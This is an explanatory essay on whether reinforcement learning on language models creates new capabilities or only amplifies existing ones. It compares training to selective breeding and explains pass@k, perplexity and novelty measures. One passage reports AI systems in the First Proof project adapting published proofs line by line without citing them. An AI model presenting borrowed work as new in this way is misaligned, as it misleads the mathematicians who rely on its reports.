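# Whether gradient-based optimisation can find solutions outside the variation its designer supplied

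## The question, and what counts as supplied variation

Selective breeding changes a population by controlling which of its members reproduce. A farmer who wants heavier sheep breeds from the heaviest ewes and rams, which works only if the sheep differ in weight for reasons that they pass on to their lambs. In a flock of genetically identical sheep, the heaviest ram is heavy because it had the best grass, and its lambs will weigh no more than any other ram's. In the breeder's equation, the response to selection is zero when none of the differences are heritable, however strictly the breeder chooses the parents. The heritable differences present when selection begins are the flock's standing variation. Mutation adds new variation later, so a breeder with enough time can select from more than the variation in the original stock.

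Most current AI systems are made in a similar way. Developers start with a program full of adjustable numbers, measure how well it performs, and change the numbers to improve it, many thousands of times over. This process may only amplify what the starting program, its data and its environment already contain, or it may be able to build something that all of them lacked. If it only amplifies, developers could in principle examine the program before training to find out what training might bring out, but that examination would not be enough if training can build new behaviour.

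A January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, prefers the comparison with breeding to the more common one with natural selection. Its reason is that developers, like breeders, choose the conditions, since they decide what text a model learns from and design its rewards. The post concedes that a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern networks, adjusts every weight on every example. One could add that breeding needs a population from which the breeder discards some members, while gradient descent usually adjusts a single network. How closely training resembles selection depends on the kind of training.

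### Weights, losses and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a set of probabilities for the next word. The calculation consists of many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are the network's weights, and large models have billions of them. The designer fixes the layout of the calculation, called the architecture. The weights usually start as random numbers, and the network learns only through changes in their values.

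A loss is a single number that measures how bad an output is. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every weight at once, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss most steeply, then repeats with fresh examples.

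Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of writing but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, write working code or solve mathematical problems. Much of the recent argument concerns post-training, which starts from the base model and everything it learned in pretraining.

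### Targets and rewards

A small puzzle shows how the two main kinds of training differ. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) defines two operations on a string of five digits. F rotates the string one place to the left, so 48213 becomes 82134. G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 48213 becomes 78213. Each problem gives a starting string and a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G, and a program checks the string after each step. For "F, then G" on 48213, the correct answer is 82134 followed by 12134.

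In supervised training the developer supplies that answer. The network assigns some probability to each of its digits, and the gradient of the loss is used to adjust every weight to make those digits more probable. The network need never have produced the answer itself. The push on its raw score for a correct digit is proportional to one minus the probability it gave that digit, so the push is strongest when that probability is near zero.

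In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a problem and a way of scoring attempts, but no answer. The model generates an attempt (one complete output) and receives a score. Training then makes the better-scoring attempts more probable and the rest less so, a rule that the policy-gradient formula makes exact. When a program does the scoring, for instance by running tests on generated code or comparing an answer with a known one, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A score of zero shows only that the attempt failed, not which digit was wrong or what a successful attempt would have looked like. If the model makes 64 attempts at "F, then G" and the checker rejects them all, every attempt has the same score, so the training step favours none of them and the model learns nothing from the problem, however short its solution.

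A model uses the same weights for every problem, so the weight changes that follow a success on one problem may make it more likely to succeed on a problem it has never solved. Experiments are needed to find out how far this effect extends.

The name of a method is also a poor guide to which situation a model is in. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the supervised loss is computed the same way wherever its targets came from. People may have written them, or a stronger model may have generated them, which is called distillation. They may also be the model's own attempts after a checker has removed the wrong ones, and then supervised training depends on what the model already produces, much as reinforcement learning does. Conversely, developers can combine reinforcement learning with a search procedure or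 outside tools to obtain attempts that ordinary sampling from the model would hardly ever yield.

### What a designer supplies

Supplied variation is the range of behaviours or components present before selection starts. In a flock, that means the animals. In machine learning, it has several sources, and people who disagree about whether a solution was "already there" sometimes have different sources in mind.

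- The architecture determines which calculations any setting of the weights could carry out.

- The initial weights are random for a network trained from scratch. For post-training they are the whole base model.

- The data include text, problems and worked answers. A worked answer to "F, then G" hands over the combination, and a bare problem does not.

- The reward determines which outputs count as better, and whether partial success earns anything. A checker that gives credit for a correct intermediate string offers some signal to a model that can only do F.

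- The environment is whatever the model can act on and observe: a game with an opponent, a physical simulator, a search engine, a computer that runs its code. It can return information that neither the weights nor the data held.

- The source of exploration is whatever makes one attempt differ from another. For language models this is usually random sampling from the model's own output probabilities.

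Exploration is the nearest counterpart to mutation, but only a loose one, because a mutation does not depend on how often an animal already behaves in a certain way. Attempts sampled from a language model come from the same probabilities that training adjusts, so they cluster around what the model already does. Training that concentrates those probabilities on a few solutions therefore also makes different ones rarer.

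Designers may not know all the variation they have supplied. No developer has read all the text used in pretraining, and a solution in an obscure part of it would surprise the developer without being new to the model. The claim that nobody foresaw a solution is therefore separate from the claim that the starting model lacked it, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

### Five grades of "outside"

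A solution can lie outside a starting model's behaviour to different degrees. With "F, then G" as the solution that training is meant to produce, there are five cases to keep apart:

1. Common. The model already solves the problem on most attempts, and training makes it more dependable.

2. Rare. The model solves it once in several hundred attempts, or once in many thousands.

3. Never combined. The model carries out F reliably and G reliably when a prompt asks for one alone, but it does not produce the two in sequence.

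4. A part missing. The model can do F and has never learned G.

5. Not representable. No setting of the weights would solve the problem. A network with room for only four digits of input cannot rotate a string of five, because the digit that it never receives has to appear in the answer.

Qu deliberately creates the cases in the middle by training some copies of small language models on F alone and others on F and G but never on a mixture. Qu describes a model as in the amplification regime if it already produces complete solutions, composition-limited if it has the parts but not the whole, and acquisition-limited if a part is missing. Amplification covers both common and rare solutions, although Qu notes that a solution that appears once in five attempts poses a very different training problem from one that appears once in 100,000.

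Li and Liu make roughly the same distinctions. They separate behaviours that the base model produces stably, behaviours in the "tail" of its distribution, and behaviours behind a "barrier", which require the model to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. They call behaviours beyond these three groups unsupported. An unsupported behaviour may still be representable, because the term is relative to the current model, budget and training process. More pretraining or new data may bring such a behaviour within reach, whereas more data would not help the network that reads four digits.

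The borders between the grades are blurred. A language model ordinarily gives every token some probability above zero, so strictly no sequence of tokens is absent from its output. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even tokens drawn at random would produce a correct chain of reasoning. In the puzzle, a program that printed two random five-digit strings would get both the intermediate and the final string of "F, then G" right about once in ten billion tries, but nobody would credit it with the solution. "Rare" therefore needs a stated number of attempts, and "never combined" means in practice that the combination did not appear within that number.

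Showing that a model lacks a part is no easier. Qu trained some models on F alone and then on 300 examples of mixed sequences. Afterwards, the models failed nearly every test of G in isolation but still used G correctly in some complete solutions, so the isolated tests did not detect something the models could do in context.

All five grades describe the starting model, which is only part of what the designer supplies. Nobody doubts that supervised training on examples of G will teach G to a model that lacks it. In that case the designer supplied G through the data, much as a breeder may introduce a trait by bringing in a ram from another flock. It is harder to show that training produced something that was in neither the model nor the data.

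### Two positions, and what they disagree about

Yue and colleagues give the main statement of the view that reinforcement learning, as developers currently use it on language models, only makes correct solutions more probable when they were already within the base model's reach. On this view, new patterns of reasoning have to come from elsewhere, for instance from distillation. Verma (2026) states the same view in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book with a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) presents a milder version, in which such training mainly elicits existing capability but can add some reasoning if it goes on for long enough.

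On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can give a model new capabilities by making single steps reliable enough to support long solutions that were previously out of practical reach. *KARL* (2026) also claims expanded capabilities, for models that work as agents rather than answering in a single turn.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, as the illustration Wang and colleagues use for their own mechanism shows. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3. The whole solution then succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.168, or about one attempt in six. Wang and colleagues treat a success rate below about 0.023 as the absence of a capability,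 a threshold they derive from seeing no success in 128 attempts, so by their standard the training has created a new capability.

But a model with a success rate of 0.0024 would solve the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time, and at least once in 128 attempts roughly a quarter of the time. Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's scope if any sampled attempt solves it, and they regard 1,024 attempts as a realistic number. By their standard, the solution was probably there before training, though rare. The two groups could therefore agree on every probability in the same training run and still report opposite answers, because the other group asks whether the model produces whole solutions in a modest number of attempts, and by that measure the solution went from practically absent to usable.

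Qu concludes that the question has no answer until someone specifies what the starting model can already do, and that many apparently contradictory results in the literature come from observing models in different states. This seems right for common and rare solutions, where the remaining choices are mostly about budget and wording. If no setting of the weights solves a problem, no way of adjusting them will. Definitions can't settle the cases in between, where it is an empirical question whether reward-based training can combine parts that the starting model never put together, and whether gradient descent can make a part that neither the model nor its data contained.

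## How researchers measure whether a solution is new

A solution is new only relative to some reference set. Researchers compare it with what the starting model already produces, with the model's training data, with earlier solutions from the same search, or with what people already know. One solution can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, if a model proves a theorem that appeared in an obscure journal but not in its training data, the proof is new relative to that data but not relative to existing mathematics.

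### Sampling the starting model

Much of the argument about reinforcement learning rests on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is about 92%, so the problem will usually count as solved. At a success rate of 0.01%, pass@256 is about 2.5%, so the problem will nearly always count as unsolved even though the model can produce the solution. With 8,192 attempts, the chance of finding it rises to slightly more than half.

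Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The curve flattens as p rises, so an estimate of p that is too low reduces the score by more than an equally large error upwards raises it. The usual remedy is to make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n without replacement would include a correct one:

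pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten attempts, one of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5. The naive formula gives 0.41.

This estimator is unbiased, so it is right on average over many repetitions, but it may still be noisy. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve. At that k, each problem scores one if any attempt succeeded and zero otherwise, and this end of the curve matters most for claims about what a model cannot do.

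### What a run of failures can show

When a model fails n times in a row, its success rate may be zero or merely small. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate compatible with those failures is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. After 256 failures, the success rate could still be about 1.2%. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calculates a bound of about 0.037% for 8,192 failures, or one success in 2,700 attempts. The bound is very loose for the much smaller samples common during training. *REIN* (2026) calculates that after 16 failures the success rate could still be as high as 13.4%, even at the lower confidence level of 90%.

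"Never solved" means that solutions are too rare to detect with the number of attempts made. Making more attempts lowers this limit but doesn't remove it, and lowering it to one in ten million would take about 30 million attempts on every problem.

Some recent methods try to estimate very small probabilities with fewer attempts. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause generation periodically and use the model's internal activations to shift the remaining budget towards the partial outputs that seem most likely to lead to the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, though for a single next token rather than a whole solution. Both methods were developed with harmful outputs in mind. If similar methods work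 for correct solutions, researchers could estimate how rare a solution is even when all their attempts to sample it have failed.

### Comparing two models problem by problem

A benchmark average can hide changes in which problems a model solves. Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's empirical support as the set of problems on which it produced at least one verified success within a stated number of attempts. They then compare this set before and after training.

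Take an invented benchmark of 120 problems. Both models solve 80 of them (kept), only the trained model solves 5 (gained), only the starting model solves 15 (lost), and neither solves the remaining 20 (never solved). Three rates summarise the change:

- The retention rate is kept / (kept + lost), here 80/95, or 84%. It gives the share of the starting model's successes that survived training.

- The discovery rate is gained / (kept + gained), here 5/85, or 6%. It gives the share of the trained model's successes that the starting model did not have.

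- The net change rate is (gained − lost) / (kept + gained + lost), here −10/100, or −10%.

The benchmark average would show only the fall from 79% to 71%, not the five gains. Wu and colleagues advise reading the rates alongside the counts, because when the starting model already solves nearly every problem, few are left to gain.

The five gains may also be due to chance in sampling. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it will solve it at least once in about 63% of samples of 256 attempts. If researchers sampled the same model twice and compared the results, the problem would count as gained 23% of the time and as lost another 23%, even with no training in between. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the problems in the set vary between samples. A second sample from the starting model would be a useful control because it would show how many gains to expect from chance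 alone.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to drawing conclusions from the average for a different reason. During training, developers commonly make eight attempts at each problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate of 12.5%, and at that rate pass@256 is so close to 100% that more training on the problem cannot raise it. Training may still make rare solutions to other problems rarer, so the average can fall even as the model learns to solve problems it could not solve before. This is a good reason to look at the gains separately, although the claim that one success leaves no room for improvement is slightly too strong. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% will occasionally produce a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 23%.

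Chen and colleagues instead track the problems that the starting model failed to solve in 256 attempts. This method needs the same control, because the model will have failed some of the problems through bad luck and would solve some of those anyway in a fresh set of attempts.

### Guesses, settings and formats

A checker that looks only at the final answer will accept a lucky guess. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A program that picked one of the 30 at random would have a 99.98% chance of answering any given problem correctly at least once in 256 attempts.

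Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 50%. At a threshold of 0.2, A covers all the problems and B covers half. At 0.8, A covers none and B still covers half. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 256, about 92% of that weight lies on thresholds below 1%, so pass@256 barely separates a model that solves a problem 3% of the time from one that always solves it.

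Raising the threshold excludes guesses, but it also excludes rare, genuine solutions. If training lifts a valid solution from 1% of attempts to 30%, Cover@0.2 rises, even though the starting model could already produce the solution. Cover@τ therefore measures reliability more than novelty. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 to limit the effect of guessing. This has a similar drawback, because a model that fails 32 times could still have a success rate of nearly 9%.

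Checking the reasoning is more direct. Yue and colleagues read the rare correct solutions by hand, and others have proposed a variant of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Yue and colleagues also tried to remove guessable problems beforehand. They asked a model for answers without reasoning and dropped the problems it got right occasionally, but less than about 5% of the time. This cut one set of 30 competition problems to 18. Guessing is less of a concern in programming problems, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

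The sampling settings matter as well. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, and values below one favour them more. A rule called top-p keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Suppose that, at some point in a solution, the model gives one token a probability of 99% and gives 1% to another token that would begin an unusual approach. At a temperature of 0.6, the second token's share falls to about 0.05%, and top-p then removes it, so no number of attempts would reveal a solution that depended on it.

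*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that sampling temperature can change the conclusion about what a model can solve. At a single temperature, a starting model never quite matched its RL-trained version, but it did when the experimenters spread its attempts over temperatures from 0 to 1.4. However, Yue and colleagues found that their starting model became less coherent at temperatures above 1.0. Researchers who claim that a model cannot produce a solution should therefore report the sampling settings as well as the number of attempts.

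A checker may reject a correct answer because of its formatting. Wu and colleagues found that a starting model often put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, which the checker rejected. The trained model had learned the format by practising on similar tasks. They rewrote the prompts and made the checker more tolerant. Without these changes, learning to leave out the spaces would have counted as learning to make palindromes. They think better formatting may still explain some of the remaining gains.

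### The probability of the solution itself

Pass@k shows which problems a model solves, but not how it solves them. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that the measure ignores the diversity of correct solutions. If the starting model solves a geometry problem with a long coordinate calculation and the trained model finds a short argument from symmetry, the problem counts only as one that both models solved.

Perplexity allows researchers to examine one solution at a time. They take a solution that the trained model wrote, feed it to the starting model, and record the probability that the starting model gives to each token in turn. For a solution Y of T tokens,

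perplexity(Y) = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log P(token | problem and earlier tokens)).

Perplexity is 1 if the starting model predicts every token in a solution with certainty, and 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half. Yue and colleagues compare the perplexities of the trained model's solutions and the starting model's own. When these are similar, they conclude that the starting model could well have written the trained model's solutions. *SAGE* (2026) treats unusually high perplexity as a sign of a new way of reasoning. Both analyses covered only two problems.

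Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution, which is a serious weakness because the average can hide a single very unlikely step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.9. Its perplexity is 1.11. If the decisive step depends on one token with a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.13. The solution still looks ordinary, even though the starting model would almost never take that step.

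High perplexity may come from unfamiliar wording rather than an unfamiliar idea. Wu and colleagues measured a starting model's perplexity on two stronger models' solutions to competition problems that the starting model had not solved. The perplexity was 1.82 for DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 8.76 for Claude Sonnet 4's. The starting model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so familiarity with R1's style probably explains much of the difference.

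*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) refines the measure for models that use a search tool by calculating perplexity separately for the search queries and the reasoning, and leaving out the text that the tool returns. It also warns that an unusual passage may not have contributed to the success. To find out which part matters, the experimenters combined one model's search strategy with the other's reasoning and checked whether the answers improved.

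### Comparison with the training data

A solution that the starting model hardly ever produces may still be in its training data. The simplest check is to look for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that the solution shares with that data. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) uses a refined version. For each word in a passage, it finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the corpus, then calculates how often the same word follows that run in the corpus. A passage full of unlikely continuations scores as novel. Gibberish would score very well, so *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) takes the harmonic mean of n-gram originality and a quality rating, which is low whenever either is low.

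A solution can be worded differently from anything in the training data without containing a new idea. In the digit puzzle, where F rotates a string and G adds three to its first digit, the answer to "F, then G" on 71946 is 19467 followed by 49467. This answer may appear nowhere in the training data, but a model that had seen thousands of worked examples with other digits could produce it without discovering anything new. Similarly, a known proof is not new just because it has been reworded. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) tries to account for paraphrase by comparing the meaning of a model's output with that of texts across the whole pretraining corpus. This should catch a reworded proof, but it can also match two texts that discuss the same theorem when only one contains the crucial step.

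All these comparisons require access to the training data. *Measuring LLM Novelty* tests the OLMo and Pythia models because their developers published the training data. Most developers of leading models do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot run these comparisons on the systems behind many of the most striking claims.

Researchers can avoid searching a huge corpus by controlling what goes into it, as Qu did with small models, some of which learned F but never G. Procedurally generated problems offer weaker protection. Dragoi and colleagues use two collections of problems that a program generates from templates, because older benchmarks may have leaked into pretraining. New numbers stop a model from recalling the answer, but the method may be in textbooks it was trained on. To show that a skill is absent, an experimenter has to control the training from the start, which in practice means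 using small models and artificial tasks.

### Comparison with earlier solutions in the same search

In evolutionary computation, where software applies mutation and selection to programs or designs, researchers often ask whether a candidate behaves differently from earlier ones. To compare behaviours, they describe each one in numbers, such as the coordinates of the point where a simulated robot stops in a maze. The program keeps an archive of earlier stopping points. A new robot's novelty score is the average distance from its stopping point to the nearest few in the archive and the current population. If the three nearest are 1, 2 and 6 metres away, the score is 3. An algorithm called novelty search selects robots by this score, regardless of whether they are getting closer to the exit.

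Another kind of archive divides possible behaviours into cells, for instance by a robot's speed and height, and keeps the best design found for each cell. A design counts as new if it fills an empty cell.

The designer decides what counts as a difference. If only stopping points are compared, two robots that take opposite routes to the same spot count as identical, and a robot that crashes in an unvisited corner scores as highly for novelty as one that walked there. The archive used for comparison also starts almost empty, so a design can be far from everything in it and still be familiar to any engineer.

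### Comparison with what people know

Board games allow an unusually direct comparison with human play. Developers can train a network on records of human games to predict a player's next move, then look up the probability it gives to another program's move. The best-known figure is one in 10,000, for move 37 in a 2016 game by the Go program AlphaGo. The accuracy of such a figure depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions, and networks have little data for distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million. Terrible moves also get low probabilities, so the figure means little without evidence that the move was good.

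In mathematics, people check whether a solution is new by searching the literature for earlier ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that, after AI systems had produced proofs for several of the open problems collected from the work of Paul Erdős, problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. For problem 728, a volunteer who had often found earlier solutions in such cases found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) adds that one may still exist, since no search can rule it out.

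Experience suggests that researchers are right to be cautious about calling a result new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries in a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems through June 2026. Among results with little human involvement and no comparable literature known beforehand, about 60 still had no known precedent. People later found comparable work for about 25 others. So roughly three in ten results that once seemed new had a precedent, and further reading can only raise that share.

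A published answer may also be hard to recognise. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which covers AI-generated proofs in a branch of analysis, records about 140 cases where the literature already contained the answer and about 115 where a published result implied it. The answer may use different terminology or follow from a more general theorem, so the project treats its claims of novelty as provisional. Even curated lists of open problems contain some with published answers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) removed one from its collection when a second review found the answer in print.

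A computer could search faster than a volunteer if it had a suitable collection to search. One option is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) explains that absence from Mathlib is a bad test of novelty because trivial statements that nobody bothered to add would count as new, as would published theorems that nobody has yet translated into Lean.

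The same paper describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contributed unpublished research problems so that AI systems could not look up the answers. In several cases in the second round, a system proved a new theorem with almost no new argument, by adapting a published proof of a similar result line by line, down to the notation, without citing it.

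## Breeding: what selection does with and without existing variation

Breeders can predict what one generation of selection will do from a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is how far the average of the chosen parents lies above the average of the whole flock. The response, R, is how far the average of their offspring lies above that same flock average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that is additive genetic variance, the part that comes from gene effects that add up and that parents therefore pass on predictably.

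Suppose the sheep in a flock average 70 kg and the breeder picks rams and ewes averaging 78 kg, so S is 8 kg. If h² is 0.3, the response is 2.4 kg, and the lambs will average 72.4 kg as adults. If the sheep in the flock were genetically identical, h² would be zero and the lambs would average 70 kg.

Heritability is a property of one population in one environment, as Hill points out in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (2010), so a trait may respond to selection in one species but not in a close relative. In the common laboratory fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, resistance to drying out responds quickly to selection. *A Reassessment of Genetic Limits to Evolutionary Change* (Blows and Hoffmann, 2005) describes an attempt to increase the same trait in *Drosophila birchii*, a rainforest species. The experimenters started from the most resistant regional population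 and selected intensely for 30 generations, but resistance did not change. The species had plenty of heritable variation in other traits, such as body measurements.

A heritable trait can also fail to evolve if it does not itself cause reproductive success. Blows and Hoffmann cite a population of red deer in which antler size was heritable and stags with bigger antlers left more offspring, yet antler size did not increase over almost 30 years. The likely reason is that well-fed stags had both bigger antlers and more offspring, so selection acted on differences in food rather than genes.

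### Selecting for several traits

Breeders usually select for several traits together, and many genes affect more than one. The equation then becomes

Δz = Gβ.

Δz lists the change in each trait. The selection gradient, β, measures how strongly selection acts on each trait with the others held constant. G is a square table with each trait's genetic variance on the diagonal and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere. When a covariance is negative, genes that raise one trait tend to lower the other.

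Suppose that fleece weight and body weight each have a genetic variance of 1 and that their covariance is −1, so whatever a gene adds to one it takes from the other. If a breeder selects equally for more of both, β is (1, 1). Fleece weight then changes by 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, and so does body weight. Each trait varies genetically, but there is no genetic variance in the direction that increases both equally. If the breeder instead selects for heavier fleeces on lighter sheep, β is (1, −1), so fleece weight rises by 2 and body weight falls by 2.

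With three traits, the block can be harder to see. If each has a variance of 1 and each pair has a covariance of −0.5, no pair looks badly constrained, and a breeder can raise any two traits together at the expense of the third. But selecting equally for all three again produces no response, because each trait changes by 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Blows and Hoffmann conclude that measuring traits one at a time, or even in pairs, can miss a complete genetic limit. Such limits may be common, because estimates of G often include directions with no variance, though Hill warns that sampling error alone can produce this result.

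Selection can still move two traits against their genetic correlation if that correlation is less than perfect. If two traits with equal variances have a genetic correlation of 0.8, then 90% of the genetic variance lies in the direction where both rise together and 10% in the direction where one rises and the other falls. (Blows and Hoffmann give 36% for the second figure, but that is 1 − 0.8², the share of one trait's variance that the other does not account for.) Selection against the correlation will therefore proceed at a fifth of the rate for uncorrelated traits.

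Experiments on the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* support this for one trait but not for another. The butterfly has two eyespots on its forewing, and genes that enlarge one tend to enlarge the other. In 2002, Beldade and colleagues still managed to breed butterflies with one eyespot large and the other small, in both combinations. Blows and Hoffmann find this unsurprising, since the correlation had left variation in that direction. In a 2008 paper, Allen and colleagues compared size with colour, meaning the proportions of black and gold in each eyespot. They could make both eyespots blacker or both more golden, but selecting for one blacker and one more golden did not make the two diverge. Size and colour had shown similar patterns of variation in the starting population, so those patterns did not predict the difference. Allen and colleagues attribute it to how the wing develops. An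 eyespot's size depends on a chemical signal from its own centre, whereas its colours depend on how the wing tissue responds to that signal, and both eyespots share that response.

### Assembling an animal that the herd lacks

Selection can take a population well past its original range without any new mutations. Suppose 20 genes affect weight, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version that are equally common in the herd. For simplicity, suppose also that each animal carries one copy of each gene. The probability that an animal has all 20 favourable versions is then (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so a herd of a thousand almost certainly contains no such animal. The average animal has ten favourable versions and the best probably has about 17.

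If two animals each have 17 of the 20 favourable versions but lack different ones, they share 14, and all their offspring will inherit those. Each offspring has an even chance of inheriting each of the other six, so one in 64 will have all 20. Selection also makes the favourable versions more common in the whole herd. When each reaches a frequency of 70%, about one animal in 1,250 has all 20, and at 90% about one in eight does.

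This corresponds to the digit puzzle's third case, in which a model can do F and G but never combines them. The favourable version of every gene was in the herd from the start, but none of the original thousand animals matched the one that selection eventually produced. If the favourable version of one gene had been missing from the herd, no programme of matings could have taken an animal beyond 19.

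Maize at the University of Illinois shows how far this can go in practice. Breeders there have selected since 1896 for high and low protein and for high and low oil, starting from a single population. After up to 17 years, according to *The Effects of Selection* (1915), protein had risen from 10.9% to 14.83% in one strain and fallen to 7.71% in another. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the figures after 100 generations:

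| | Starting population | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

Geneticists used a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines at generation 70 to estimate how many genes affected oil content. Hill reports that about 50 regions of the genome contributed to the 17-point difference between the lines, each adding no more than about 0.3 points. With so many small contributions, the original maize could hardly have contained a plant with the high-oil version of nearly every region. Hill attributes most of the response to variation among the founding plants, but some of it must have come from later mutations, so the experiment does not show exactly how much recombination alone would have achieved.

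### How far the original variation can go

In 1960, the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out a limit for selection on the variation present at the start. In any finite population some variation disappears by chance, because some animals' genes happen not to reach the next generation. The additive variance shrinks by a fraction 1/(2N) per generation, where N is the effective population size, roughly the number of parents after allowing for the fact that some leave more offspring than others. If a great many genes each have a tiny effect, selection itself hardly changes the variance, and the response shrinks at the same slow rate. The total is then

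R₁ + R₁(1 − 1/(2N)) + R₁(1 − 1/(2N))² + … = 2N × R₁,

where R₁ is the response in the first generation. For the flock that gained 2.4 kg in its first generation, an effective size of 20 gives a total of 96 kg, which would more than double the sheep's weight. With a limited number of genes the limit is lower, because selection runs out of unfavourable versions to replace.

Robertson's limit also implies a trade-off between speed and final result. Choosing only the top 20% of animals gives a larger response in the next generation than choosing the top half, but it leaves fewer parents, so the population loses variation sooner. If the breeder can measure only a fixed number of animals, keeping the top half maximises the total response, which is about 40% higher than with the top 20%.

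All this depends on recombination. In *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population*, Barton and Sachdeva (2024) model individuals that copy themselves without recombination or mutation. The descendants of one starting individual eventually take over, so the final population can be no better than the best individual at the start. It is usually worse, because the best type begins as a single copy and may well die out by chance. When selection is strong and log fitness follows a bell curve, the surviving type is typically only two to three standard deviations above the starting average, even in large populations. In the herd with 20 genes, that would mean about 15 to 17 favourable versions, whereas selection with recombination can reach all 20.

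When selection is weak compared with chance, the expected gain matches Robertson's limit, so the advantage of recombination appears under strong selection. People dispute whether breeding is a good model for AI training, but the comparison shows that "selection on existing variation" can mean either picking from a fixed list of complete solutions or a process that can also take solutions apart and reuse the pieces.

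### What mutation adds

Breeders long ignored new mutations because useful ones are rare and most experiments were short. Hill (1982), in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, calculated what they should contribute. If mutations are as likely to raise the trait as to lower it, the response eventually settles at a steady rate per generation:

R = 2N × i × σ²ₘ / σ.

N is again the effective population size. The selection intensity, i, is the selection differential divided by σ, the standard deviation of the trait. σ²ₘ is the genetic variance that new mutations add each generation.

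The formula follows from the two earlier ones. In a population with no other genetic variation, one generation of mutations produces a heritability of σ²ₘ/σ². The selection differential is iσ, so by the breeder's equation the first response is iσ²ₘ/σ. This is tiny, but as the favourable mutations spread, their total contribution grows to 2N times this first response, as in Robertson's limit. New mutations keep arriving, so after enough generations the population always has some at every stage of spreading, and the response no longer declines.

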